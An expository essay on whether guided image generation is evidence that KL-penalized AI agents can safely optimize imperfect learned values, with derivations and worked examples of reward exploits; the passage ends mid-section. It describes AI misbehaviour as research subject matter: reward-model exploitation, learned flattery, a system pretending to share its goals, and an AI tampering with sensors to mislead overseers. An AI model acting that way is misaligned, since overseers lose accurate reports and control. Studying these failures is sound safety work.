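# Optimization strength against a learned prior: what guided image generation suggests about KL-regularized AI agents

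## Fragile values, learned priors and optimization pressure

Mild optimization is a family of AI safety proposals in which a system deliberately stops short of maximizing its objective, because the people who wrote the objective may have got it wrong. The proposals respond to an old worry that a powerful system with a nearly correct description of human values could still bring about a future nobody wants. Since 2022, part of the case for mild optimization has drawn on image generators. These programs push a picture toward a request, such as "a face", while a learned model keeps it close to ordinary pictures, and the resulting faces mostly look like faces. Developers balance a similar push and constraint when they train chatbots.

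### The claim that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the best-known version of this worry in his essay *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009). He argued that a future of any worth needs a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals.

Yudkowsky argues by imagining minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part of it. A mind without boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that didn't care whether feelings were about something real might fill the future with the sensation of discovery without anything being discovered. If a mind didn't value conscious experience, there might be real discoveries but nobody to enjoy them. In a companion essay, *In Praise of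 Boredom*, Yudkowsky put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list of qualities for which losing even one would forfeit most of the future's expected value.

He claimed only that more than one of these omissions is fatal, not that all of them are. An omission does little harm by itself. Many people are blind to some part of human value, and the world survives them. The damage comes when the blind spot belongs to a strong optimizer, a system that searches widely for whatever rates highest by its own goal and can bring it about.

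*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) formalizes this mechanism as a theorem. People care about several attributes of the world, and a robot optimizes a proxy utility function that includes only some of them. The proxy rises whenever an included attribute rises. If the robot's optimization converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state, because attributes compete for resources. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between comfort and novelty, and its proxy counts only comfort. Each hour it moves from novelty to comfort raises the proxy, so it stops only when novelty has no hours left.

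The harm from omitting an attribute depends on how the attributes combine. In the hours example, if true value is the product of the two attributes, an even split is worth 2,500 and the agent's choice is worth nothing. If true value is the sum, both are worth 100 and the omission does no harm. Yudkowsky's thought experiments amount to a claim that human values behave more like the product. This is plausible for consciousness but less obvious for some of the other values. The theorem also applies only to proxies that omit attributes, not to those that include every attribute but weight them slightly wrong.

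### Grace's reply from faces

Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, thought that second kind of error was the one relevant to modern AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero. She found this a strange sense of "fragile" that implies little about smaller errors, which are what she expected from a system that learns to mimic something from a large body of data.

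She compared human values to human faces, which are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet machine-learning systems that learn to produce faces do not leave out the nose. She showed eight pictures from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that generates portraits, and said that she had not cherry-picked them. She reported that almost none of the site's faces are blatantly misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person who writes down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose. She guessed that in 2009 the plan for AI looked closer to writing values down, and that people kept the conclusion after deep learning had changed the method.

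Elsewhere in the same essay, Grace considered the distance, d, between the goals an AI system acquires and the human goals its trainers aimed at. People's values already differ, so d need not be zero for the outcome to be acceptable, and the dispute is about how large d is. She named two things that increase d. Training uses a finite number of examples, so the fit is never exact. Training might also produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share the goal, in which case its real goal could be almost anything. She thought d may well be very small if developers avoid such a system. An AI that learned her values as well as it learns faces might carry them out better than she does.

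The faces don't support the "carry them out" part of the claim. The website runs StyleGAN, a network that turns a string of random numbers into a portrait in one pass, without searching for the most face-like picture possible. An agent that acts on values, however, has to compare outcomes and pick good ones, and a more capable agent can compare more of them.

### Modelling, scoring, and scoring under search

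"Learning what a face is" can refer to at least three abilities, and much of the argument between Yudkowsky's side and Grace's comes from switching between them.

*Modelling typical examples* means capturing how ordinary cases vary, well enough to produce new ones. StyleGAN does this for faces, and a language model does it for text. To test such a model, a tester draws samples and checks whether they look right.

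*Scoring examples* means assigning a number to a candidate produced elsewhere, for example to rate how face-like a picture is or how helpful an answer is. The test of a scorer is its accuracy on new, ordinary candidates.

*Scoring reliably under search* means that scores still track what people want on the candidates that a search selects for their high scores. A scorer can pass every accuracy test on ordinary candidates and still do badly on these.

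Suppose a scorer of written answers is right 999 times in 1,000, and the other time it scores a worthless answer above every sound one. A user who takes one answer at random gets one of these worthless answers 0.1% of the time. A system that draws 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a worthless answer about 10% of the time. With the same scorer, that figure rises as the number of draws increases, to 63% with 1,000 draws and more than 99.9% with 10,000.

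Small errors of the kind Grace had in mind do not have this effect. Suppose the score differs from true value by at most ε on every possible candidate. The truly best candidate then scores at least its true value minus ε, and the top-scoring candidate scores at least as high. The top-scoring candidate's true value is at least its score minus ε. Full maximization therefore loses at most 2ε, so Grace is right that a uniformly small error is harmless. But this bound requires the score to be accurate on every candidate. Accuracy on typical candidates gives no such guarantee for strange ones, and a strong search will select a strange candidate if it scores highest.

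*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that when a main system trains against a learned reward, its training objective includes exploiting that reward's mistakes. Imitation looks less risky, because the only pressure is to match the examples in a dataset. Grace's portraits are evidence about imitation, but they don't show whether a learned score stays reliable when a system searches for outputs that score highly. The people who took up her analogy in 2022 soon moved on to systems that combine imitation with optimization pressure, using guidance in image models and KL penalties in language models.

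### A prior and a push in image generators

A *learned prior* is a network's model, learned from examples, of what is ordinary in a domain such as pictures, text or actions. A *proxy score* is the number that the system optimizes, such as a classifier's confidence that a picture contains a face. *True value* is what the designers want, which the proxy score only approximates.

Most discussion of guided image generation concerns diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a forward process that gradually corrupts real data until only noise remains. The model learns to reverse this process by solving many small denoising problems. To generate a picture, the program starts from random noise, uses the network to estimate the picture underneath, moves to a slightly less noisy version, and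 repeats. As *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) notes, the network's estimate only partly determines the next step. The network supplies broad direction early on, when the noise is heavy, and finer detail as the noise thins.

Run like this, a diffusion model only samples from its prior. Guidance adds a proxy score to raise. In the version that *Generative Models* (2026) describes, the sampler uses a separate classifier to compute which small change to the half-noisy picture would make a chosen label more probable. It adds that change to its ordinary denoising step, with a strength set by a single number, the guidance scale. Each step therefore moves the image toward both ordinary pictures and the label.

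### A prior and a push in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies comparable optimization pressure to a model's behaviour. It trains a *policy*, which is the probability that the model gives each possible response to a prompt. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual steps.

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example responses.
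2. They sample two responses to the same prompt from that model, and a judge picks the better one.
3. They fit a reward model to many such choices. The fit assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference x between the two rewards, through the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.
4. They train the policy to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with.

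The starting model in step 4 is the *reference policy*. It corresponds to the prior in image generation, and the reward model supplies the proxy score. Staying near the reference makes sense because the responses in step 2 came from it. The further the policy drifts, the less its responses resemble the ones the reward model learned from.

The penalty uses the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy give to samples from the new one:

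KL(new, reference) = Σ new(x) × ln[ new(x) / reference(x) ]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a model can answer a question only plainly or with flattery. The reference policy answers plainly 90% of the time and flatters 10% of the time, and after training the split is 50–50. The divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.37 nats, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order.

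Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence, where the coefficient β converts nats into points of reward. Suppose flattery scores one point higher than a plain answer. The move to 50–50 then raises the average reward by 0.4 points. That gain far exceeds the penalty of about 0.05 points when β is 0.1, but is smaller than the penalty of 0.51 points when β is 1.

The KL divergence grows slowly as the chosen response gets rarer under the reference policy. In this example, a policy that always flatters has a divergence of 2.3 nats, while one that always gives a response to which the reference assigned one chance in a million has a divergence of 13.8 nats. The second response is 100,000 times rarer, but its divergence is only six times as large. The penalty completely rules out only responses with a reference probability of exactly zero. The divergence also measures departure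 from the reference policy, not harm, so a policy can give a bad response with almost no penalty if the reference policy already gives it often. Even so, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this penalty the most popular regularizer (a device that limits how far training moves a model) and reports that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026.

### What the restraint is for

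Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure of a goal tends to stop tracking the goal once people optimize for the measure. The 10,000 draws in the example above show this on a small scale.

*Over-optimization* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true value falls. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, over-optimized language models can produce nonsense text. An *exploit* is an output with a very high proxy score and low true value.

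*Mild optimization* covers any design meant to avoid that stage by stopping short of maximizing its objective. Examples include a KL penalty and a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the prior's outputs.

A guided image generator searches for a high score while a prior restrains it, and people can look at the images it makes. The question is whether its successes are good evidence that an agent with imperfect learned values and a KL penalty toward a reference policy would avoid the worthless future Yudkowsky described and still accomplish enough to be worth building.

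## The argument to be judged, premise by premise

Grace's essay appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, in October 2022. Within days, a debate in the comments about the most face-like possible picture turned into a comparison between image guidance and RLHF.

### From the most face-like picture to guided diffusion

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied to the face analogy in one line: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AI systems can learn what a face is, but said that the picture such a system rates as most face-like does not look much like a human face.

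A commenter, cfoster0, thought the request was confused. A machine-learning researcher who asked a generator for its ultimate face would feed it the most probable random input. StyleGAN draws its input numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable input is all zeros, which produces an ordinary face like the one cfoster0 posted. Soares presumably meant searching for the picture that gets the highest score from a discriminator (the network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones while StyleGAN trains). But people don't generate faces that way, and cfoster0 asked why it should be the test.

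Leo Gao, an AI researcher, answered that it is the right test because people who ask an AI for a really good essay want the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one. He added that the most probable essay is a single word, or one word repeated over and over if the calculation corrects for length. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but so many sequences have about 60 heads that in practice nobody will ever see 100 heads. The most probable result may therefore be neither typical nor good. Getting a good result requires a score, and Gao demanded that the score stay reliable under heavy optimization.

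Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, replied that newer image generators don't maximize a score. DeepDream, an older Google program that altered pictures to more strongly activate chosen parts of a classifier, did work roughly as Soares described. Guided diffusion combines a model of ordinary images with a discriminator that compares the image with the request. Cannell thought both were necessary because a discriminator learns only the boundaries between categories, which isn't enough to generate a picture. An essay generator built this way would sample from realistic essays that are also good. He suggested building planners the same way, with a model of possible futures in place of the image model.

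Cannell and Gao also talked past each other for a while about whether optimization can "break" an objective. Cannell said that more optimization gives better results according to the objective. Gao agreed, and said this was the problem, since the objective isn't quite what people want. Another commenter pointed out that a harder search against StyleGAN's own discriminator would probably produce something horrifying. Cannell answered that people don't run that search unless they want something horrifying. He added that if the complaint was now that these systems work only when people use them correctly, then everyone agreed.

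### Gao's concession and his objection

On 16 October, Gao accepted much of Cannell's description. He wrote that classifier guidance does put optimization pressure on face-likeness and regularizes that pressure by distance from the prior. The equivalent for essays, he said, would be RLHF with a KL penalty. He agreed that the regularization keeps images realistic and that removing it gives "terrible nightmare images". This makes image results relevant to agents in a way that Grace's portraits were not, because guidance pushes a generator's output toward a higher score.

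His objection was that regularization works because "you trade off quality for typicality". Faces come out well because they are common in the training pictures, and he predicted that a model trained on everything except faces would struggle to make good ones. He considered this trade fatal for planning because most good futures look strange from the present, so a system held close to the ordinary can't reach them. He also expected that, because an AI's model of the world is imperfect, the restraint would in practice apply to plans rather than outcomes, which would keep the system from doing anything very different from what people have done before.

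Part of this follows from the KL penalty, which is the same for a brilliant solution as for an exploit that is equally rare under the reference policy.

Cannell replied that developers would retrain a planner on its own earlier plans, so it would gradually learn to do new things, and that people imagine unfamiliar futures fairly easily. Retraining would address the complaint about novelty, but it would also change the reference policy. A limit on how far the policy moves in each round doesn't limit how far it ends up from human behaviour after many rounds.

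David Johnston, another commenter, disputed the tradeoff itself. Given what he knew of machine learning, he called it extraordinary to claim that every increase in regularization makes performance worse. Gao had not put it that strongly, and a calculation shows how they could both be right. Suppose the scorer of written answers places one worthless answer in 1,000 above every sound one but ranks the sound answers perfectly, and the sound answers have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a system draws n answers and keeps the top-scoring one, the average true value of the answer it keeps is 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

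| Answers drawn | Chance of a worthless result | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 |

Drawing fewer answers is a form of restraint. Cutting the number of draws from 1,000 to 30 more than doubles the average value, as Johnston would expect, but cutting it further to one loses almost half of that value, which is the loss Gao had in mind.

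The example also shows why Gao thought the drawback could be fatal. Suppose a task needs an answer that turns up once in 10,000 draws. With 30 draws, the system has a 0.3% chance of finding it. The system needs about 6,900 draws for an even chance, and that many draws also give it a 99.9% chance of drawing a worthless answer that the scorer rates higher.

### The five premises

The argument from guided images to safe agents needs five premises, though nobody in the thread wrote it out in full. The first premise refers to *objective pressure*, which is the weight of the proxy score relative to the prior.

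1. A guided image generator and a KL-penalized agent have the same form of objective, in which objective pressure raises a proxy score and a learned prior resists.
2. In image generators, some intermediate pressure gives pictures that fit the request and still look right.
3. The same holds when the score is a learned estimate of human values and the prior covers behaviour.
4. An agent at that pressure accomplishes enough to be worth building.
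5. Developers will find that pressure and keep to it.

If all five premises are true, imperfectly learned values need not lead to the worthless future that Yudkowsky described. Gao accepted the comparison of objectives and agreed that the results in image generation are good. He doubted that a learned score of values would hold up as well, and he denied that a restrained planner could do enough.

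Algebra can settle whether the two objectives match, but whether real samplers and training runs reach the optimum is an empirical question. A trained network may also end up pursuing something other than what its objective rewards. That possibility hardly arises for a denoising network, but it does for an agent that makes plans.

The evidence on intermediate pressure comes from experiments that raise the guidance scale, or the weight on a reward model, and compare the proxy score with a better measure of quality. The width of the good range matters as much as its existence. In the example above, if worthless answers are one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the best number of draws falls from about 30 to about 10. A developer who didn't know this and still drew 30 would get an average value of 0.72, compared with 0.82 from 10 draws. If the range is narrow, a developer needs to know the score's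 error rate in advance, which is hard to measure for a score of human values.

### Where values may differ from pictures

The most direct reply to Grace on the premise about values is Jenner and Treutlein's *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk). They agreed with her that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, and gave the same kind of bound as the 2ε result. But they expected a learned objective to be close to perfect in situations that people understand and completely wrong in some others.

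Their main example is an AI that tampers with every sensor to make its overseers believe, wrongly, that all is well. A reward model trained on people's comparisons might be about right in normal situations and still give this outcome a high reward, because those people would approve of it. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since they would approve every time. They argued that even a perfect prediction of what people would say in any comparison would be unsafe to optimize.

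Most of this difficulty doesn't arise with pictures. Nearly everything people want from a portrait is visible in it, so a viewer would notice a missing nose. With an action, much of what people care about happens out of sight or later on. The good results of image guidance therefore come from a domain where a quick look is an unusually good check on the score. Evidence about how learned rewards err, and what happens to those errors over a long series of actions, is more informative about values than more good results from image generation.

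Jenner and Treutlein also rejected the face analogy. They argued that face generators show AI can sample well from an existing distribution, but nobody has examples of superhuman performance to learn from. The obvious alternative is to optimize against a discriminator, but current discriminators fail when optimized against. This is a good reply to Grace's portraits but a weaker one to Cannell, whose guided generators do neither of those things. A guided model can produce a combination of features that no training picture contains, so the open question is how far beyond its examples it can go before the results get worse.

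### Whether the restraint leaves enough, and lasts

Jenner and Treutlein argued that the danger depends on how hard the goal is. Driving a car from one place to another requires nothing strange. But a system that reliably achieves a goal currently beyond all of humanity must, almost by definition, find new and strange routes to it. They expected most such routes to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Together with Gao's objection, this creates a dilemma for mild optimization, because the tasks for which a powerful AI would be most useful may be the ones that the restraint prevents.

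The dilemma is less severe for work that people already know how to do. An agent that did familiar work competently and at low cost would be valuable even if it never had an original idea, and a reference policy trained on human behaviour gives such work a reasonable probability. The premise could hold for office work but fail for preventing all diseases, one of their examples of a difficult goal. Experiments that target outcomes the prior has rarely produced can show roughly where the premise stops holding.

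Cannell's remark that people don't push image generators into horror assumes that people can see the horror and have no reason to want it. Grace had made a related point about incentives. As Jenner and Treutlein restated it, if more ambitious goals lead to bad outcomes in practice, people will hold back until alignment catches up. The two agreed that people probably won't build something they know will turn out badly. But competition makes goals harder. A campaign might use an AI to place advertisements well enough to win an election, but once the other side has one too, the campaign has to win against a powerful AI.

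People might also fail to notice that outcomes are getting worse, or their methods might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly. The table of draws shows a sudden failure of this kind. Between 100 and 1,000 draws, the average true value drops from 0.90 to 0.37 while the score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. This premise therefore depends on what developers can measure and what their competitors do, and we can learn little about either from evidence about image quality.

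### Turner's case against needing a robust score

Gao's demand for a score that survives optimization rests on the assumption that a good agent searches for whatever its evaluator rates highest. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejected that assumption in a series of essays. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he called robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He agreed with the pessimists that a search over all possible plans will exploit an imperfect evaluator, and concluded that designers should stop building agents that search that way.

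In Turner's account, values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Someone who values candy has thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for it when it is in view or planning to get some when hungry. A person who lost one of these tendencies would still value candy. But when an evaluator's score is fully maximized, one badly overrated plan is enough to determine the result.

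Turner illustrated the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, or about working hard itself. If he cares about her ratings, they have to be right for every plan he can imagine, since he benefits from any plan she overrates. If he cares about working hard, he has no reason to look for her mistakes. Turner extended this to agents that can think about their own thinking. An agent that wants diamonds might consider simulating a superintelligence that would trick it into overrating a plan. It can predict that being tricked would yield few diamonds, so it looks for better ways to make them. Such an agent may still overrate a plan by accident, but it isn't searching for plans it will overrate. People choose in much the same way when they pick the most appealing of five plans for an afternoon, and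 we don't expect that to end in disaster.

Commenters on these essays replied that the problem had only moved. If an AI's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, a plan the AI regards as an ingenious way to make diamonds is an exploit to the programmer. Another commenter asked why training would instil the intended values rather than others. Turner proposed rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, and he acknowledged that this account leaves real questions open.

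If Turner is right, the premise about values becomes easier to satisfy, because the learned score only has to be good enough to train sound habits and does not have to withstand a capable planner looking for its errors. But RLHF is itself a search for high-scoring responses, even when the model it trains does not itself optimize for the score. If a sampled response exploits an error in the score, training reinforces it. Turner's argument therefore applies to the plans an agent makes after training, while the KL penalty limits how far training can push the policy toward exploits.

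## Writing guidance and KL-penalized training as one formula

The argument from images to agents starts from the claim that a guided generator and a KL-penalized agent have the same form of objective. Gao and Cannell agreed on this but did not derive it. The derivation takes a few lines, and the result also predicts the optimization pressure at which an exploit takes over.

### The optimum of KL-penalized training

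Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference policy gives to an output x, and let r(x) be the proxy score of that output. KL-penalized training maximizes the following quantity over all policies π, where the average E is over outputs drawn from π:

E[r(x)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Now define a particular policy π* by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the score:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

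The constant Z is the sum of π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z. Put this in place of r(x) in the objective and the π₀ terms cancel:

E[r(x)] − β × KL(π, π₀) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) uses this identity to describe reward-guided image generation. The identity holds for any kind of output as long as Z is finite.

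This optimum is the *tilted distribution*, which is the prior multiplied by exp(s × proxy score) and renormalized. The objective pressure s equals 1/β. It is often easier to compare two outputs, a and b, because Z then drops out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp(s × [r(a) − r(b)])

In the earlier flattery example, the reference policy flattered 10% of the time, and flattery scored one point more than a plain answer. When β is 1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e, and the optimal policy flatters 23% of the time. When β is 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the optimal policy answers plainly four times in 10,000. The optimal policy approaches the reference policy as β goes to infinity, and concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs the reference policy can produce as β goes to zero.

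### The target of classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained classifiers on noisy versions of labelled photographs and used them to guide a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture x given a label y is proportional to p(x) × p(y|x), where p(x) is the prior over pictures and p(y|x) is the classifier's confidence in the label. In early experiments with a model trained without labels, they found that they had to multiply the classifier's push by a constant s greater than 1. The target then becomes

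p(x) × p(y|x)^s = p(x) × exp(s × ln p(y|x))

This is a tilted distribution whose proxy score is ln p(y|x). Because the logarithm of the product is a sum, the sampler can add the classifier's gradient to an ordinary denoising step. If the classifier gives one picture a confidence of 0.9 and another 0.3, a guidance scale of 1 weights the first 3 times as heavily as the second, and a scale of 3 weights it 27 times as heavily. Higher scales therefore give pictures that fit the label better but vary less.

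Almost all modern text-to-image systems use a variant of guidance that needs no separate classifier, introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). One network learns to denoise both with and without the label, and the sampler uses the difference between its two predictions to steer the image toward the label. The table converts the settings to a common measure of optimization strength.

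| Method | Prior | Proxy score | Pressure s |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalized training | Reference policy | Reward model's score | 1/β |
| Classifier guidance of a model trained without labels | p(x) | ln p(y\|x) | Guidance scale |
| Classifier guidance of a model that already takes the label as input | p(x) | ln p(y\|x) | Guidance scale + 1 |
| Classifier-free guidance, where a scale of 1 means no extra push | p(x) | ln p(y\|x), implied by the two predictions | Guidance scale |

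The third row has the extra 1 because a model that takes the label as input already samples from p(x) × p(y|x).

The same value of s can produce different optimization strengths. If a developer doubles every reward and also doubles β, the optimal policy stays the same although s has halved. Strength depends on s times the gap in scores between outputs, so a developer cannot use a guidance scale that works for images to choose a safe β for a language model. The scores also have different ranges, since a log-probability cannot exceed zero and a typical reward model's score has no upper limit.

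KL-penalized training can also be translated into guidance. In *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance*, Oertell, Sun and colleagues (2025) start with a reward that never exceeds zero and define a label that each picture gets with probability exp(s × r(x)). Exact guidance toward that label samples from the KL-penalized optimum, so a developer can train a classifier instead of running reinforcement learning.

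They also describe a problem familiar from RLHF. A classifier trained on pictures from the prior may be unreliable on the pictures that guidance produces. In the worst case, the guided sampler makes some pictures exp(s × R) times as often as the prior does, where R is the range of the reward. With a range of 5 and a pressure of 3, that is about 3 million times as often. Their remedy is to keep retraining the classifier on guided samples.

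### Korbak's Bayesian reading

The formula for guidance came from Bayes' rule, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies the same rule to language models. The paper treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as evidence about which outputs are wanted, and the tilted distribution as the posterior.

To make this literal, they define an event with probability exp(r(x)), which requires the reward to be zero or less. Suppose the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The optimal policy then writes what the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. Drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each with probability equal to its chance of being inoffensive would give the same result.

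A pressure above 1 gives the classifier's judgment extra weight. At a guidance scale of 3, the classifier's factor is p(y|x)³, which is the probability that three independent judges, each as confident as the classifier, would all give the label y. The formula therefore treats one classifier's judgment as three independent ones. Independent judges would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out, whereas cubing one classifier's probability counts the same mistake three times.

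Korbak and his co-authors use the Bayesian account to explain the penalty's purpose. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. This happens even when the reward is perfect, and a chatbot with only one answer would still be undesirable. They point out that reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades text, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF seems to succeed because it moves the policy toward a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

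That is encouraging for the comparison with images, since guidance aims at a target of the same form. But an inaccurate score produces the wrong target. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. An exploit is a failure of the first kind, because the posterior follows correctly from evidence that is wrong. They acknowledge that language models can find and use such errors in reward models.

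### Three outputs under rising pressure

A small invented example shows how the tilt treats an exploit. Suppose the reference policy can produce three kinds of output:

- Ordinary outputs have probability 0.99, a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.
- Good outputs have probability 0.01, a proxy score of 5 and a true value of 5.
- The exploit has probability e⁻³⁰, or about one in 10 trillion, a proxy score of 15 and a true value of −10.

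The proxy scores every output correctly except the exploit. At a pressure of 2, the three weights before renormalization are 0.99, 0.01 × e¹⁰ = 220 and e⁻³⁰ × e³⁰ = 1, so 99.1% of outputs are good. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| s | β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 99% | 1% | 10⁻¹¹% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
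| 1 | 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.00001% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45% | 99.1% | 0.45% | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.02% | 59.7% | 40.2% | 9.0 | −1.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 14.9 | −9.9 | 29.7 |

The mean proxy score rises from each row of the table to the next. Mean true value peaks at about 4.94, near a pressure of 1.9, and then falls sharply.

To find the point where the exploit overtakes the good outputs, set their weights equal:

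e⁻³⁰ × e^(15s) = 0.01 × e^(5s)

Taking logarithms gives 15s − 30 = 5s − 4.6, so s = 25.4/10 ≈ 2.54. In general, the exploit becomes more likely than the good output once s times its score advantage exceeds the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it is under the prior. Here the advantage is 10 points, and the exploit is e^25.4 times rarer.

Subtracting the KL penalty from each policy's reward gives the same result. At a pressure of 3, β is one third. A policy that always gives the exploit has a KL divergence of 30 nats, so it loses 10 of its 15 points and nets 5. One that always gives a good output has a divergence of 4.6 nats, so it loses about 1.5 points and nets 3.5. At a pressure of 2, the penalty is half a point per nat, and the good output nets about 2.7 points while the exploit nets zero.

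Near the crossover, small changes in pressure have large effects. Each increase of 0.23 in s multiplies the odds of the exploit against a good output by 10. Mean true value stays above 4.5 only while s is between about 1.4 and 2.2, or β between about 0.45 and 0.74. A developer who halves β from 0.6 to 0.3 goes from one of the best settings to one of the worst.

Here too, the exploit's rarity affects the crossover only through its logarithm. If the exploit's probability were e⁻⁶⁰, 10 trillion times smaller, the crossover would move only from 2.54 to 5.54. A larger scoring error can remove the good range. With a probability of e⁻³⁰ and a proxy score of 50, the exploit overtakes the ordinary outputs at a pressure of 0.6. Good outputs would not overtake the ordinary ones until 0.92, so good outputs are not the most common kind at any pressure.

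These numbers show that a prior can limit an exploit while still allowing useful optimization, and that it stops doing so abruptly. They don't show where real systems lie on such a curve. Finding that out requires measured guidance sweeps and equivalent experiments on language models.

### The peak of the formula and a sample from it

*Activation maximization* is a search for the input that makes a chosen unit or class score of a network as high as possible. Soares's "maximally-facelike image" would be the result of such a search with no restraint. A regularized version also rewards plausibility. If plausibility means log-probability under a learned prior, the search maximizes

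s × r(x) + ln p(x)

This is the logarithm of p(x) × exp(s × r(x)), the same expression as before. The search returns the single picture for which that expression is highest, whereas guidance is meant to draw pictures with probability proportional to it. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) describes this as the difference between finding a point, which is optimization, and drawing from a distribution, which is sampling.

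The KL penalty makes the difference through a term that is easy to overlook. Expanding the divergence turns the training objective into

E[r(x) + β ln π₀(x)] + β × H(π)

where H(π), the entropy, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Without the entropy term, the best policy would always give the one output with the highest r(x) + β ln π₀(x), which is what regularized activation maximization finds. With it, a large group of fairly good outputs can outweigh one output with a higher peak.

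Extending the three-outcome example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the good 1% consists of a million different outputs with a probability of 10⁻⁸ each, the ordinary 99% consists of 99 million outputs with the same probability each, and the exploit is still a single output. The table stays the same because it depends only on the totals for each kind, but the peak changes. The log-height of each good output is 5s − 18.4 and that of the exploit is 15s − 30, so the exploit becomes the peak at a pressure of 1.16 instead of 2.54. At a pressure of 2, a perfect search for the peak returns the exploit every time, while a perfect sampler returns it 0.45% of the time.

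The grotesque pictures that come from searching for a maximum are therefore weak evidence about guided generators, even when both use the same score and prior. Good guided pictures are equally weak evidence that searching for the score's maximum would produce good pictures. A planner that picks the single best plan is closer to activation maximization, while a policy that samples its actions is closer to guidance. But sampling helps only because there is just one exploit. If there were a million exploits, each with that probability, the crossover for sampling would also fall to 1.16.

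### Where the samplers miss the target

The two methods share a target, but neither reaches it exactly. Guidance misses it because the sampler acts on half-noisy pictures. Lu shows that an exact sampler would raise the classifier's confidence in each clean picture that the noisy one might become to the power s, then average the results. Standard guidance averages first and then raises the average to the power s, which gives the same result only when s is 1.

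Suppose one noisy picture is equally likely to become a clear face, with a confidence of 1, or a clear non-face, with a confidence of 0. A second noisy picture will definitely become an ambiguous picture with a confidence of 0.5. At a pressure of 3, an exact sampler gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.125, a ratio of 4 to 1. Guidance gives both a weight of 0.125.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove that classifier-free guidance does not in general sample the tilted distribution. Their first counterexample has a one-number "picture" x, equal to a label c plus noise, where both c and the noise come from a bell curve with variance 1. For the label c = 0, they could solve exactly for what guidance produces. They did this for two common samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which does not.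 Their formulas give these variances:

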